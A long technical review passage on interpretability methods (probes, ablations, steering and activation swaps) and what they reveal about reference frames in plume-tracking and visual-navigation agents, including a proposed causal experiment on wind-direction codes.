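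Suitable pairs are harder to find later in a task. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) restricts its swaps to the start of each attempt, when both objects are in view and the robot is in the same state in both runs. Once the runs diverge, a swap may transfer differences in arm position along with the choice of object. The method may therefore miss computations that matter only during grasping.

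### How these tests can mislead

Editing a network's activations can put it into a state that no real input produces. Suppose a layer encodes an angle by its cosine and sine, so the pair is (1, 0) at 0° and (0, 1) at 90°. Combining the cosine from 0° with the sine from 90° gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as far from the origin as the pair for any real angle. Rotating the pair by 30° avoids this problem, but adding the same vector at every angle doesn't.

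*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such edits can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. The researchers built a small network with three hidden units that assigns inputs to class A when the units' total activity is positive. When they added the average difference between the classes to two class B activations, the network assigned both to class A, as intended. But in one case, all the activity came from a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural member of class A. When the researchers moved that edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, the network no longer assigned it to class A.

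In an extension of this example, the same edit produced class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, including contexts where the unedited network would not output C. A steering edit that works in one wind or room therefore needs testing in others. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far edited activations lie from natural ones and checking whether normally silent units become active. Some departures from natural activations are harmless, because movement along a direction that the later layers do not use cannot affect the output.

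If a network encodes the wind angle in two places, erasing one copy may not change its behaviour, even if the network normally uses that copy. A plume-tracking network also senses the wind again at every time step, so it can rebuild an erased code. Researchers can erase the code at every step and in several layers, then train a new probe on the edited activations to check whether the angle can still be decoded. However, erasing more increases the risk of damaging something else in the network.

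An ablation can make a policy fail by disrupting everything the policy does. Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from one pathway in BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. Accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points on spatial questions but by 32.3 points on non-spatial ones, so the drop is not evidence that these directions have a specifically spatial role. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) attributes a robot policy's collapse after its features were zeroed to broad sensitivity, not to a specific role for those features.

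Researchers sometimes fit a simple model that predicts an agent's turns from its activations, then vary that model's inputs. This shows how the simple model responds, but the network may respond differently. Measures computed from the network itself can also be poor substitutes for an intervention. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) studied MTU3D, a model that locates objects in three-dimensional indoor scenes. In its main encoder, attention weights and first derivatives both suggested that objects mostly influenced their neighbours. But when the researchers patched activations, the effects were about as local as a random baseline in all four layers.

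### Directions that matter but are hard to read

Two studies from 2026 show how far reading and causing can come apart. Neither involves an agent that navigates.

Zhang and colleagues asked whether training on images changes how language models answer spatial questions posed only in text. In each of ten models, they used the difference between the average activations for text and for images as a candidate direction. They then erased this direction while the model answered text questions.

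A spatial feature's effect on behaviour can be tested by erasing the direction that represents it in a network's activations and measuring the change in accuracy. In the model Chameleon-7B, erasing such a direction at one early layer reduced accuracy by 27.6 points on a task that asks whether a series of movements leads back to the start, while accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose by 5.6 points. The effect was specific to that direction. When the erasure covered the first eight layers, accuracy fell 15.2 points more on the spatial task than on the logic task. With random directions that removed equally large parts of the activation, the average difference was −1.9 points.

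The researchers then tested whether such directions encode positions. They computed the true endpoint for each of 250 sets of movements and trained probes on the whole activation. Across the ten models, the probes predicted whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start with 83% to 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. The directions that affected behaviour predicted this only weakly, and most scored less than three standard deviations above random directions.

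A model can also encode a feature without using it. A probe of a model called Emu3 identified whether the endpoint was ahead or behind with 90% accuracy, but the model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the same questions correctly.

In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, erasing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy by 75.7 points on a task about the arrangement of coloured objects. Steering at the same layer, by strengthening the direction or adding a constant amount of it, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses the signal at or near its full capacity. A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a direction.

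Erasing a direction in a navigation network can change a behaviour even if the direction doesn't encode the feature being tested. For example, a direction that encodes whether a plume tracker smells odour may contain no information about the wind, but erasing it could stop all upwind turns. To show that a direction encodes the wind angle, researchers need to write different values into it and check that they produce different, predictable turns.

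The study gives less reason to expect that the spatial codes of navigation networks will be hard to read. Its directions were found by contrasting text with images, not by searching for position, so their poor encoding of position is not very surprising. The models also answered questions rather than moving, so the study has no equivalent of a closed-loop run.

### Scores that overstate steering effects

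Researchers often select sparse autoencoder features because their activity predicts a behaviour, then steer with them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether features that predict a behaviour more strongly also affect it more strongly. They used four language models and tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each task, they chose the ten features with the largest probe coefficients. A coefficient is the predicted change in the log-probability of the correct answer per unit of movement along the feature's direction. They then steered each feature slightly up and down on new prompts and measured the actual change.

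The coefficients were typically about 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects, depending on the model, and had the opposite sign for 21% to 50% of the feature–task pairs.

The difference in size is much larger than noise alone produced in simulation, but it depends on how the researchers chose the features. For features chosen by a different statistical method, the coefficients were about 20 to 35 times as large as the effects that the network's gradients predicted.

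The sign result is weaker than it looks because many coefficients were so uncertain that noise alone would have reversed nearly half the signs. Better evidence comes from the 80 pairs for which the coefficient and the gradient-predicted effect were both clearly different from zero. The two had opposite signs in 22 of those pairs.

One reason for the gap is that a probe's result for a feature includes the effects of everything that varies with that feature. Guo and colleagues give an example with two numbers that are always equal, where the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first number predicts the output perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, but changing that number alone has no effect on the output. In a plume tracker, the two numbers could be two copies of the heading, only one of which affects the turn.

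Another reason is curvature, since a probe fits one slope across many situations, whereas the effect of a small edit depends on the slope at the current activation. Ablation adds a third complication because the size of the edit varies with the feature's activity, and the network may be more sensitive to the feature in some situations than in others.

Gradients were much better predictors. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in the activation, and it takes one backward pass per prompt to compute. For the features with the largest coefficients, it correctly predicted the sign of the effect in all 380 steering tests and predicted the size almost exactly. The estimates became unreliable for large edits. At five times a feature's highest observed activity, they were off by more than half in 39% to 60% of cases.

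The factor of hundreds may not carry over to a small navigation network. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, while each activation had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so almost all of a typical steering edit pointed in directions along which the observed activations did not vary. Thousands of time steps from a layer of 64 units could cover far more of the possible directions, although correlated quantities would still be a problem.

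*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) found the sign problem in a robot policy called π0.5, where clamping a feature that predicted movement in one direction made the robot move that way less often. Probes trained on labelled movements also had the wrong sign. In another policy, OpenVLA, most of the clamped features moved the arm in the predicted direction.

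This makes the 30° test harder to interpret, because if an agent turns right after an edit that should turn it left, the edited directions may encode heading, or they may encode the egocentric wind angle but have a reversed effect. The interchange example can separate these explanations, since the agent should turn 15° to the right if the directions encode heading, and 150° to the left if they encode the egocentric angle with a reversed but equally strong effect.

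## Wind direction in plume-tracking agents

The plume-tracking agents of Singh and colleagues suit these methods well because their inputs include wind direction relative to heading, and the researchers recorded the trained networks' activity. The work was first released as a preprint in 2021, then published in a journal as *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2023).

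### The simulated plume

A source releases about 100 small puffs of odour per second into a uniform wind of 0.5 metres per second. The wind carries the puffs along, random nudges scatter them sideways, and each puff grows and becomes more dilute as it ages. The arena measures 12 by 10 metres.

The agent acts 25 times a second. Each time, a recurrent layer of 64 units combines the three inputs (odour concentration and the two egocentric wind components) with its own previous activity. The agent then turns by up to 45° and moves forward by up to 10 centimetres. An episode lasts at most 12 seconds.

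The agent earns a large reward for coming within 20 centimetres of the source and small ones for getting closer. It pays a small cost for each time step and a larger one for straying more than 2 metres from the plume. Nothing in the reward mentions wind or heading. Singh and colleagues trained 14 networks, first for a million steps in constant wind and then for four million in changing wind, and analysed the five that found the source most often. They tested them in four conditions:

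| Condition | Wind direction | Odour |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0° throughout | Normal |
| Switch-once | Turns 45° anticlockwise once | Normal |
| Switch-many | Turns by up to 60° about every 3 seconds | Normal |
| Sparse | 0° throughout | 40% as many puffs |

While the agents detected odour regularly, they flew towards the source, either straight or weaving in and out of the plume's edge. After about half a second without odour, they made large movements, mostly across the wind. After a second or more, they usually spiralled or swung from side to side.

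### What the activity shows

Singh and colleagues computed the *principal components* of the 64-dimensional activity, the directions in which it varied most. Five to eight of them accounted for 90% of the variance. They then plotted this low-dimensional activity and coloured each point by a quantity that might matter for the task. Four quantities formed orderly patterns of colour: the agent's heading relative to the ground, the time since it last met odour, a running average of the odour concentration, and a running average of how often it met odour.

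Linear models for the two averages had a mean R² across the five agents of 0.91 for concentration, averaged over about 0.3 seconds, and 0.59 for encounters, averaged over about 1.9 seconds. The researchers chose both time windows to give the best fit, which slightly inflates the scores. For heading and time since the last odour, the evidence is the colouring of the plots, with no score to compare with a baseline or another frame of reference.

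The egocentric wind angle is not among the four, and finding it would have meant little, since the network receives the wind's two egocentric components at every step. In the preprint, each wind input can range up to 3 metres per second in either direction, which is the wind's speed plus the agent's top speed. That suggests the input includes the wind created by the agent's own flight. If so, the network has to add the agent's forward speed to one component to get the ambient wind, but a linear probe could do that addition on its own.

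Singh and colleagues list heading among the quantities that go beyond the current sensory input. They measure it anticlockwise from the arena's x axis, so it appears to be an absolute feature.

### Heading without a compass

The agents have no compass and see no landmarks, so rotating the wind, plume, source and agent together changes neither their inputs nor the network's activity. A probe of that activity therefore cannot distinguish a heading of 180° in a wind of 0° from a heading of 270° in a wind of 90°.

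So these networks cannot, in general, encode heading relative to the ground. Any heading signal must be relative to something the agent has sensed or done, such as the present wind, an earlier wind or its own past turns. The signal can still look like ground heading on a plot if some wind directions are more common in the data than others, as they are here. The analysis pooled episodes from the constant, switch-once and switch-many conditions, and in the first two the wind is always at 0° or 45°. In constant wind, heading is the egocentric wind angle with its sign reversed, as the section on probes showed.

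The colours could thus come from at least two codes. One is the current egocentric wind angle, which needs no memory. The other is the angle between the agent's heading and the direction the wind had *before* it changed, which the network could maintain by keeping track of its own turns. This second code would be useful. Consider two moments in a switch-once episode:

| | Earlier wind | Current wind | Heading | Current wind relative to heading | Earlier wind relative to heading |
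|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0° | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| After the switch | 0° | 45° | 225° | 180° | 135° |

At both moments the agent faces straight into the wind and its wind sensors give the same reading. But the odour released before the switch still lies in a line along the old wind direction. The agent is flying along that line at the first moment and 45° off it at the second, and it needs some memory to tell the two apart.

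There is indirect evidence that the networks remember wind direction. Singh and colleagues also trained networks without recurrence, which received only the last 2 to 12 observations, covering at most about half a second. Longer histories significantly improved performance when the wind switched direction, but made no significant difference when it was constant. The recurrent networks generally outperformed all of these networks, by the widest margin in switching wind. These results are equally consistent with a memory of wind direction and a memory of recent odour.

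The researchers also estimated from the trained weights how long an input's influence lasts. Most timescales were under half a second, but the slowest in each network ranged from 2.3 to 4.7 seconds. Since the wind changes about every 3 seconds, that is long enough to last through a change in the wind. Representing an angle takes two numbers, such as a sine and a cosine, but in one of the five agents only one timescale exceeded about half a second. These estimates come from a linear approximation to a nonlinear network, so they do not rule out a longer-lasting code.

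Singh and colleagues compare the heading signal with the compass in the fly brain. The comparison is loose because a fly's compass can use visual landmarks as a reference, and these agents have only the wind.

### Predicting actions is not changing them

To find out how much the four quantities matter for performance, Singh and colleagues trained a random forest to predict each agent's actions from those quantities and the agent's current sensor readings. They sorted the actions into six classes (left, centre or right, each fast or slow).

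| Agent | Always guessing the most common action | Forest with current readings only | Forest with all seven inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 74% | 84% |
| 2 | 28% | 49% | 67% |
| 3 | 39% | 69% | 82% |
| 4 | 44% | 53% | 70% |
| 5 | 40% | 74% | 84% |

They then shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the forest's accuracy fell. Time since the last odour was always one of the two most important inputs. Heading ranked between the two odour averages in four of the five agents.

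The table is decent evidence that the agents' actions depend on more than the current readings. The importance scores are harder to use because they describe the forest, not the network. The forest receives the true heading from the simulator and can combine it with the egocentric wind to compute the wind's direction relative to the ground, which the network never has. Ground heading can also be a proxy for whatever the network does track. In the two-row example above, ground heading separates the two moments perfectly (180° against 225°), but the remembered wind angle would too.

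Shuffling is also less reliable when inputs are correlated. In constant wind, shuffling the headings but not the wind readings produces combinations that never occur in flight. Each input can also partly replace the other, so both can score low even if the directional information they share is essential. Singh and colleagues call the estimates approximate for this reason.

Neither the preprint, including its eight appendices, nor the journal article reports an ablation, a steering edit or a swap of activations. The weight analyses describe the trained networks without altering them.

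### The plume's centreline and the current wind

For the study's best-known behavioural result, Singh and colleagues used a different pair of frames. They measured the agents' *course*, the direction of movement over the ground, relative to both the nearby plume *centreline* and the current wind. They defined the centreline as the line the puffs would follow without the random sideways nudges.

The two measures agree in constant wind but differ after the wind changes direction. Suppose the wind has blown at 0° for a while and then turns to 45°. Two seconds later, the puffs released since the turn form a 1-metre line from the source at 45°. The older puffs have also drifted 1 metre in the new direction, but they still form a line parallel to the x axis. An agent 5 metres out has to fly at 180° to follow this older part of the plume towards the source, whereas straight upwind is 225°.

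All five agents followed the plume rather than the wind. In the switch-once condition, their courses clustered around the direction opposite to the centreline, about 45° away from upwind. In the switch-many condition, their courses also lined up with the centreline.

It is less clear how much this reveals about the network. The data came only from successful flights, during the phase when the agent was meeting odour at least every half second. An agent that stays in contact with a narrow plume while approaching the source has to move along the plume on average, whatever it computes. The result does rule out the simple policy of flying straight upwind whenever there is odour and searching when it disappears. At full speed, that policy would carry the agent sideways out of the older stretch at about 1.8 metres per second, and its courses would peak at upwind. But the result does not show that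 anything in the network represents the centreline, because an agent could produce the same courses by holding its direction while it smells odour and turning back when it doesn't.

Another observation by the researchers supports this simpler reading. When the wind changed direction while an agent was well inside the plume, the agent carried on as before until it reached the edge. If it always turned to face the wind, an agent with a heading of 180° would have turned 45° to the left. The wind change is an intervention on the network's input, and the agent apparently did not respond to it immediately. The formula used earlier for the +30° test assumes that the agent always turns to face upwind, so it is too simple for these agents, at least while they are in odour.

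Singh and colleagues predicted that flying insects would follow the plume's centreline more visibly when the wind changes direction. The nearest test so far involves walking flies, which track one edge of an odour plume. According to Rockefeller University's *Flies use directional memory to track a scent*, they can do this even when the plume lies at right angles to the wind. This supports the idea that the plume's shape can override the wind, though the flies tracked an edge, not the centreline.

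*Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to understand Odor Plume Tracking* extends the simulations to walking agents, which made fine adjustments to their orientation relative to the centreline, while flying agents made broad turns. In a principal component analysis, the walking agents' network activity had fewer dimensions than the flying agents', but this doesn't show which directions either network encodes.

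### True wind is not the same as absolute wind

Hu, Abe and colleagues (2025) made the sensors more realistic in *Deep reinforcement learning trains agents to track odor plumes with active sensing*. Their recurrent agents received the egocentric direction of the wind they felt and the angle of optic flow, the apparent motion of the ground beneath them. The agents found the source, and Hu and colleagues conclude that they did so by combining the two signals to compute the true wind direction.

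"True" here means the ambient wind, as opposed to the apparent wind. This is easy to confuse with an absolute direction, but the equation of van Breugel and colleagues from the first section shows the difference. Write β for the ambient wind's angle relative to the heading, β = ζ − φ. The equation becomes

v · sin(γ − ψ) = sin(γ − β)

where γ is the direction of airspeed and ψ the direction of travel, both relative to the head, and v is the ratio of ground speed to wind speed. The compass heading φ and the compass direction of the wind ζ have disappeared except for their difference. An agent that feels the wind and sees the ground can therefore recover the true wind relative to its own body, with no compass at all.

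The agent has to turn to work out the ambient wind direction, but it only needs to know how far it turned, not which way it was facing. Suppose it flies straight ahead and feels the wind from 45° to its left, so γ = 45° and ψ = 0°. One equation cannot fix both the speed ratio v and the ambient wind direction β. The agent then turns 90° to the left, still travels straight ahead, and feels the wind from directly in front. With γ and ψ both 0°, the equation gives sin β = 0, so the ambient wind must be at 0° (from behind) or 180° (from ahead). Before the turn, it was therefore at 90° or −90°. Putting 90° into the first equation gives v = −1, which is impossible for a ratio of speeds. The wind was therefore at −90°, which gives v = 1 and means it was crossing the agent's body from left to right.

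Hu and colleagues' evidence for active sensing is behavioural. Agents that received the true wind direction as an input mostly flew at top speed. Those that had to infer it flew more slowly and changed speed more often, and recent changes in the wind strongly affected their speed and turns. This is consistent with manoeuvring to improve an estimate of wind direction, but an agent might also slow down simply because its course is less certain. Hu and colleagues do not report editing the networks.

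Recovering the true wind from one of these agents with a probe would be a stronger result than finding the egocentric wind in the earlier ones, because the network would have had to combine two inputs nonlinearly and over time. The probe would still need to compare β with the compass direction ζ. By the rotation argument above, only β is available to the agent unless it has another cue to absolute direction.

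### Frames that enter through the actions

An agent can also get an absolute frame from its action set. *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence*, by Rando, James and colleagues, is the clearest case. Its agents respond only to odour and have no map, wind sensor or neural network. They use a table that lists the value of each action in each of a small number of odour states. They still learn to fly upwind in odour and to cast across the wind when they lose the odour.

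One of the journal's reviewers pointed out how an agent that cannot sense the wind could learn to go upwind. The agent moved up, down, left or right on a grid, which the reviewer called "an implicit allocentric representation". The source was always in the same place, so "left" always meant upwind, and the agent only had to learn that left was a good choice. The reviewer asked whether it could still learn if it could only go forwards, go back or turn. A second reviewer added that insects often navigate in an egocentric frame, which may not correspond to movements fixed to the ground.

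Rando and colleagues accepted that the agent needs to know the mean wind direction, and they renamed the actions upwind, downwind, crosswind-left and crosswind-right. They did not accept that the frame is allocentric, since it depends on the wind and not on landmarks. When the wind direction is constant, actions defined by the wind and actions defined by the grid describe every flight equally well. The two definitions differ only if the wind turns, because only actions defined by the wind would turn with it. The new labels are therefore a claim about conditions that were not simulated, and they leave open how the agent would detect a change in wind direction.

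The same reviewer proposed sorting navigation algorithms by the spatial information they use: egocentric computation only, a single directional cue such as the wind, allocentric directions, or a full map. Under this scheme, the agents of Singh and colleagues need at most a single directional cue, because their inputs and actions are egocentric.

A similar ambiguity affects work in more complex flows. In *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents to find odour sources in the swirling wake behind a cylinder. In one setting, agents with a short memory reached the source in 0.2% of trials, while agents with twice the memory reached it in 84.7%. The longer-memory agents had learned to move across the stream in the same direction as the local crossflow, at roughly 1.9 times its speed. The flow quantity relevant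 to this strategy is the cross-stream velocity rather than the upwind direction. But the stream enters from the same side in every trial, so "across the stream" is also a fixed direction in the simulation. Zhao and colleagues randomised the positions of the source and the agent to stop the network from memorising places, but this does not stop it from learning fixed directions.

### When a wind-relative frame becomes absolute

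Piro and colleagues, whose agent moves relative to a running estimate of the local wind, removed the assumption of a known mean wind. Their agent also uses a table, and its only internal state is the number of steps since it last detected odour. At each step it updates the wind estimate Ū from the local velocity u:

Ū ← (1 − α) · Ū + α · u, with α = 1 − e^(−1/τ)

The wind memory τ, measured in steps, sets how quickly the estimate changes. Each new reading has a weight of 63% when τ = 1 and 1% when τ = 100. At τ = 100, the weight of the old estimate takes about 70 steps to fall by half.

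The researchers tested three flows. In the mild wind, which was about as strong as the turbulent fluctuations, the success rate hardly depended on τ and was well above the 50% to 70% of a hand-written rule that surges upwind and casts. But the flight paths differed greatly. Agents with a long memory swept from side to side and backtracked, while agents with a short memory barely moved sideways in the wind-relative frame. In fixed axes, the same short-memory flights wandered widely across the mean wind, because the wind-relative frame kept rotating. Inferring a strategy from trajectories alone therefore requires choosing a frame, and that choice can determine whether the agent seems to cast.

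When the wind was twice as strong, the wind-relative frame effectively became an absolute one. Success rose to at least 93%, and agents with long and short memories behaved similarly.

With no mean wind, a long memory also fixes the agent's frame of reference, but this doesn't help, because the agent averages over unrelated gusts and its estimate of "upwind" settles on an arbitrary heading. With the longest memories, the agent performed worse than a blind outward spiral. It performed best with a memory of around 5 steps, close to the roughly 7 steps over which odour detections at one place remained correlated.

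Piro and colleagues also moved trained agents between winds. Policies learned in the mild wind worked in the strong wind with essentially no loss, but policies learned in the strong wind with a memory of 10 steps or more lost much of their performance in the mild wind. These policies used a strategy that relied on a dependable estimate, and that strategy did not transfer. Learned absolute directions cannot explain the loss, because the agents' actions are defined relative to the wind in both conditions. A transfer test alone therefore cannot show which reference frame a neural network uses.

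The designers of these agents chose the reference frame themselves, so there are no hidden layers to probe. Designers of network-based trackers often choose it too, through the input they give the network. *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (France and Daescu, 2026) reduces the wind to one of eight directions relative to the agent's heading before passing it to the network. The network finds the source in 94% of held-out trials, which shows that a coarse egocentric angle is enough for the task. Because the input is already egocentric, though, the network has little need to convert between reference frames.

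| Agent | Wind information | Actions | Source of any fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Two egocentric components | Turn, move forward | None; wind in the test data mostly near 0° |
| Hu and colleagues | Egocentric felt wind and optic flow | Turn, change speed | None reported |
| France and Daescu | One of eight egocentric directions | Turn or cast, then step forward | None in the wind input or actions |
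| Piro and colleagues | Running local estimate | Along or across the estimate | A strong wind or a long memory |
| Rando and colleagues | None | Along or across the mean wind | The action set |

### The missing experiment

None of these studies edits a directional code inside a trained network and measures how the agent's turns change. France and Daescu's method removes weak neurons, but it does so to keep the network small during training. The experiment would take little work or computing time on the agents of Singh and colleagues, who published their code and data and needed about 16 hours on one workstation to train and evaluate each network.

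The researchers would first separate two candidate angles, the directions of the current wind and the earlier wind relative to the agent's heading. These two are enough because rotating the whole scene changes nothing for the network. The researchers would vary the size of the wind switch and the agents' headings independently, so that neither angle predicts the other. They could then fit a probe to each angle and check that the two probes pick out different directions in the 64-unit layer.

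A swap can then show which angle the policy uses. For example, an agent might be flying along the older stretch of a plume at a heading of 180°, just after the wind has turned from 0° to 45°. The source run has a steady wind of 0° and a heading of 150°, so both angles are −150° and the agent should turn 30° left to face upwind.

| What the policy steers by | Turn without an edit | After swapping the current-wind code | After swapping the earlier-wind code |
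|---|---|---|---|
| Current wind | 45° left | 30° left | 45° left |
| Earlier wind | none | none | 30° left |
| Neither | none | none | none |

Each of these turns fits within a single time step, so the researchers can read the result from the agent's next action, before new odour or wind readings correct the turn. They would need to repeat the swap with the agent outside the plume, where the wind may matter much more. They would then edit whichever code passes the test by +30° to check that the turn follows the size and sign of the angle.

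The outcome in the last row of the table is a real possibility, because the agents carried on unperturbed when the wind changed direction. If neither swap changes the turn, the next code to edit is the one for time since the last odour, which the random forest ranked above heading. If that code controls the switch from tracking to searching, setting it to a high value while the agent is still inside the plume should make the agent start casting.

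## Goal direction in visual navigation agents

The plume trackers receive the wind's egocentric direction as an input, but an agent that navigates by camera usually isn't given the direction of its goal. If its reward depends only on reaching the goal, it may learn to represent where the goal lies relative to its body, or it may manage with something cruder, such as how closely its current view resembles a picture of the destination.

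### Cities and simulated rooms

Mirowski and colleagues hoped that the goal network of their 2018 city agent would pass on a relative direction. Their decoder's error was about 60°, compared with 90° for guessing, which is weak evidence that it did. The goal network passes only 64 numbers to the network that chooses actions. In a transfer experiment that bears on the same question, the researchers trained one agent on four areas of Manhattan, with a separate goal network for each. They then froze its image encoder and action network and trained a new goal network for a fifth area, around Wall Street. The resulting agent performed about as well as one trained on all the areas together.

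The frozen action network had learned nothing about Wall Street, so the 64 numbers are unlikely to be map coordinates. They could encode something that works in any area, such as a relative direction, a recommendation to turn or go forward, or the goal's compass direction together with the agent's heading. Compass directions would work because north is the same all over Manhattan.

The agent did worse on unfamiliar goals than it would have if it had learned a general rule for subtracting positions. When the researchers excluded a quarter of the possible goals from training, the agent later failed to reach 11% of the excluded goals when they were grouped in squares about 250 metres wide, and 38% when the squares were about 1 kilometre wide. It still covered the first half of the distance in a similar number of steps in both cases (229 and 243), so its goal code seems to have been roughly right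 but too coarse for the final approach. However, some of the larger squares contained several of the landmarks that define goals, so parts of the goal input were also new to the network.

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) examined individual units in agents trained on two tasks in simulated rooms. In the point-goal task, the agent receives its distance and direction to the target at every step. In the object-goal task, it receives only the identity of an object to find. The researchers moved all the agents along the same routes, which a person had chosen to include collisions and detours. They trained decision-tree models to predict various quantities from the 512 units of each agent's recurrent layer.

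In the point-goal agents, these models could predict the target's distance and direction even from untrained networks, as expected, since the networks receive both as inputs. The object-goal result is more informative. The models predicted the target's distance, direction and visibility better from the more successful of the two trained agents, which found its target in 46% of episodes, than from untrained networks.

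Dwivedi and colleagues then removed units by fixing them at their average activity. In the object-goal agent, removing the ten units that contributed most to predicting whether the target was visible made its routes much less efficient, while removing 50 random units had little effect. The agent therefore depends on units that help predict whether the target is visible, but the test does not show whether it uses the target's direction.

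In the point-goal agent, the probe's label for a group of units was misleading. Removing the 50 units most useful for predicting distance from the starting point reduced success almost to zero. But the top-ranked unit was nearly constant, and six of the 50 also ranked among the top 50 for predicting distance to the target. Removing only those six drastically reduced success.

### Finding the place in a photograph

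In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph taken somewhere in a building and must go to where the camera stood. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained many versions of one agent on this task in scans of real buildings. At each step, an encoder processes the current camera image and the goal image. Its output goes to a recurrent memory, which the agent uses to choose whether to move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10° left or right, or stop. The agent succeeds if it stops within 1 metre of the goal in at most 1,000 steps. Training rewards it for succeeding and for shortening the walking distance to the goal, but provides no label for the goal's direction.

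The agent has never seen the test buildings and receives only images, so, like the plume trackers, it has no access to world-fixed coordinates. The network could instead compute the goal's *relative pose*, the position and orientation of the goal camera relative to the current one.

Computing a relative pose generally requires matching parts of one image with parts of the other. For example, a door frame on the left of the current view and in the centre of the goal image is a clue to how the two camera poses differ. The versions of the agent differ in how early they allow this matching. *Late fusion* encodes each image separately and joins the two summaries at the end, after much local detail may have been lost. *Channel stacking* combines the two colour images into one six-channel image, so the first layer receives both. A variant also rearranges small blocks of pixels into extra channels,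 so a single filter covers a larger part of both images. *Cross-attention* compares patches of one image directly with patches of the other.

Monaci and colleagues trained the agents under two simulator settings. An agent that hits a wall slides along it in one setting and stops, as a real robot would, in the other.

| How the encoder combines the images | Success, sliding | Success, no sliding | Correct poses, trained with sliding | Correct poses, trained without |
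|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 13.8% | 12.8% | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Late fusion, rearranged pixels | 12.5% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| Stacking | 83.2% | 44.6% | 29.3% | 26.9% |
| Stacking, rearranged pixels | 83.6% | 31.7% | 41.6% | 31.9% |
| Cross-attention, reward only | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Cross-attention, pretrained on poses | 90.5% | 81.7% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

To get the scores in the pose columns, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a nonlinear probe of about 3 million parameters to predict relative pose from its output. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 2 metres and 20° of the true pose, and the score covers only image pairs with enough overlap. The two pose scores in the last row are identical because both agents use the same frozen encoder.

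Late-fusion agents hardly learned the task. Stacking worked well with sliding but much less well without it. The cross-attention agent never succeeded when it learned from reward alone, but it performed best when the researchers first trained its encoder on labelled poses. An encoder that supplies relative pose is therefore very useful, but reward was too weak a signal to train the architecture best suited to computing it.

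Encoders trained on reward alone also capture pose poorly. By a stricter standard of 1 metre and 10°, the best of them got about 18% of poses right, compared with 92% for the pretrained encoder. The comparison does not include an untrained encoder, but one agent that never reached a goal provides a rough baseline. Monaci and colleagues trained its encoder from scratch underneath a frozen action network from another agent. That encoder still got 23% of poses right by the looser standard, so the late-fusion scores of 26% to 30% are not much better.

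### Pose accuracy and success

Monaci and colleagues report a clear correlation between navigation success and pose accuracy. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation is about 0.67 for the twelve agents without pose pretraining whose encoders they probed. These agents are not independent, because the three with the highest pose scores all use the same original encoder, with or without further training.

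The link between pose score and success rate also has large exceptions. With sliding, plain stacking reached 83% success with 29% of poses correct, while a late-fusion agent with almost the same pose score reached only 12.5% success. Without sliding, plain stacking succeeded more often than stacking with rearranged pixels but had a lower pose score.

Even a perfect correlation across agents would not show that any of them uses pose to steer. Early fusion makes it easier to compare images in general, which also helps an agent recognise that it has arrived and should stop. The architecture could therefore raise both scores without the policy using pose. Causation could also run the other way, because an agent that often gets close to its goal collects more nearby views of it, which its encoder can learn from. Monaci and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the effect of sliding, in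 which agents that cannot slide keep getting stuck, rarely see the goal and so get little practice at comparing it with the current view.

To investigate this, the researchers moved weights between agents that used stacking with rearranged pixels:

| Agent, tested without sliding | Success | Correct poses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without sliding | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Trained with sliding, then trained further without it | 65.7% | 41.4% |
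| Only the encoder transferred, then trained further | 38.5% | 41.6% |
| Only the action part transferred, then trained further | 6.1% | 26.1% |

This is better evidence than the correlation, because the architecture and the test are the same in every row. Replacing the encoder improved both scores. But the encoders differ in many ways besides pose accuracy, and most of the gain in success appeared only when the whole agent was transferred. The second and third rows have nearly the same pose score but very different success rates.

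A causal test would change only the pose code. When the goal is 40° to an agent's left, researchers could find the part of the encoder's output that carries the goal's direction and replace it with the same part recorded when the goal is 40° to the right. If the policy steers by this code, the agent should turn right while still avoiding the furniture in front of it. The swap might have to last several steps, because the recurrent memory could preserve the old direction. Monaci and colleagues do not report such a test.

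### Steering without readable coordinates

An agent can also steer reasonably well when a linear probe finds no goal position in its activations. In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot in two stages to drive to a named object, such as a chair. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher that receives exact geometry from the simulator. Its inputs include the goal's position and bearing in the robot's body frame, the robot's velocity and the positions of 50 obstacle clusters.

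A second network, the student, then learned to turn a camera image and a written instruction into the activation of a 256-unit hidden layer in the teacher. The teacher's remaining layers, kept frozen, convert this activation into wheel speeds. The student reached its target in 90% of trials in the training room, 81% in a new room and 71% on a real robot. A network trained to copy the teacher's actions directly reached the target in 60%, 49% and 40% of trials, respectively.

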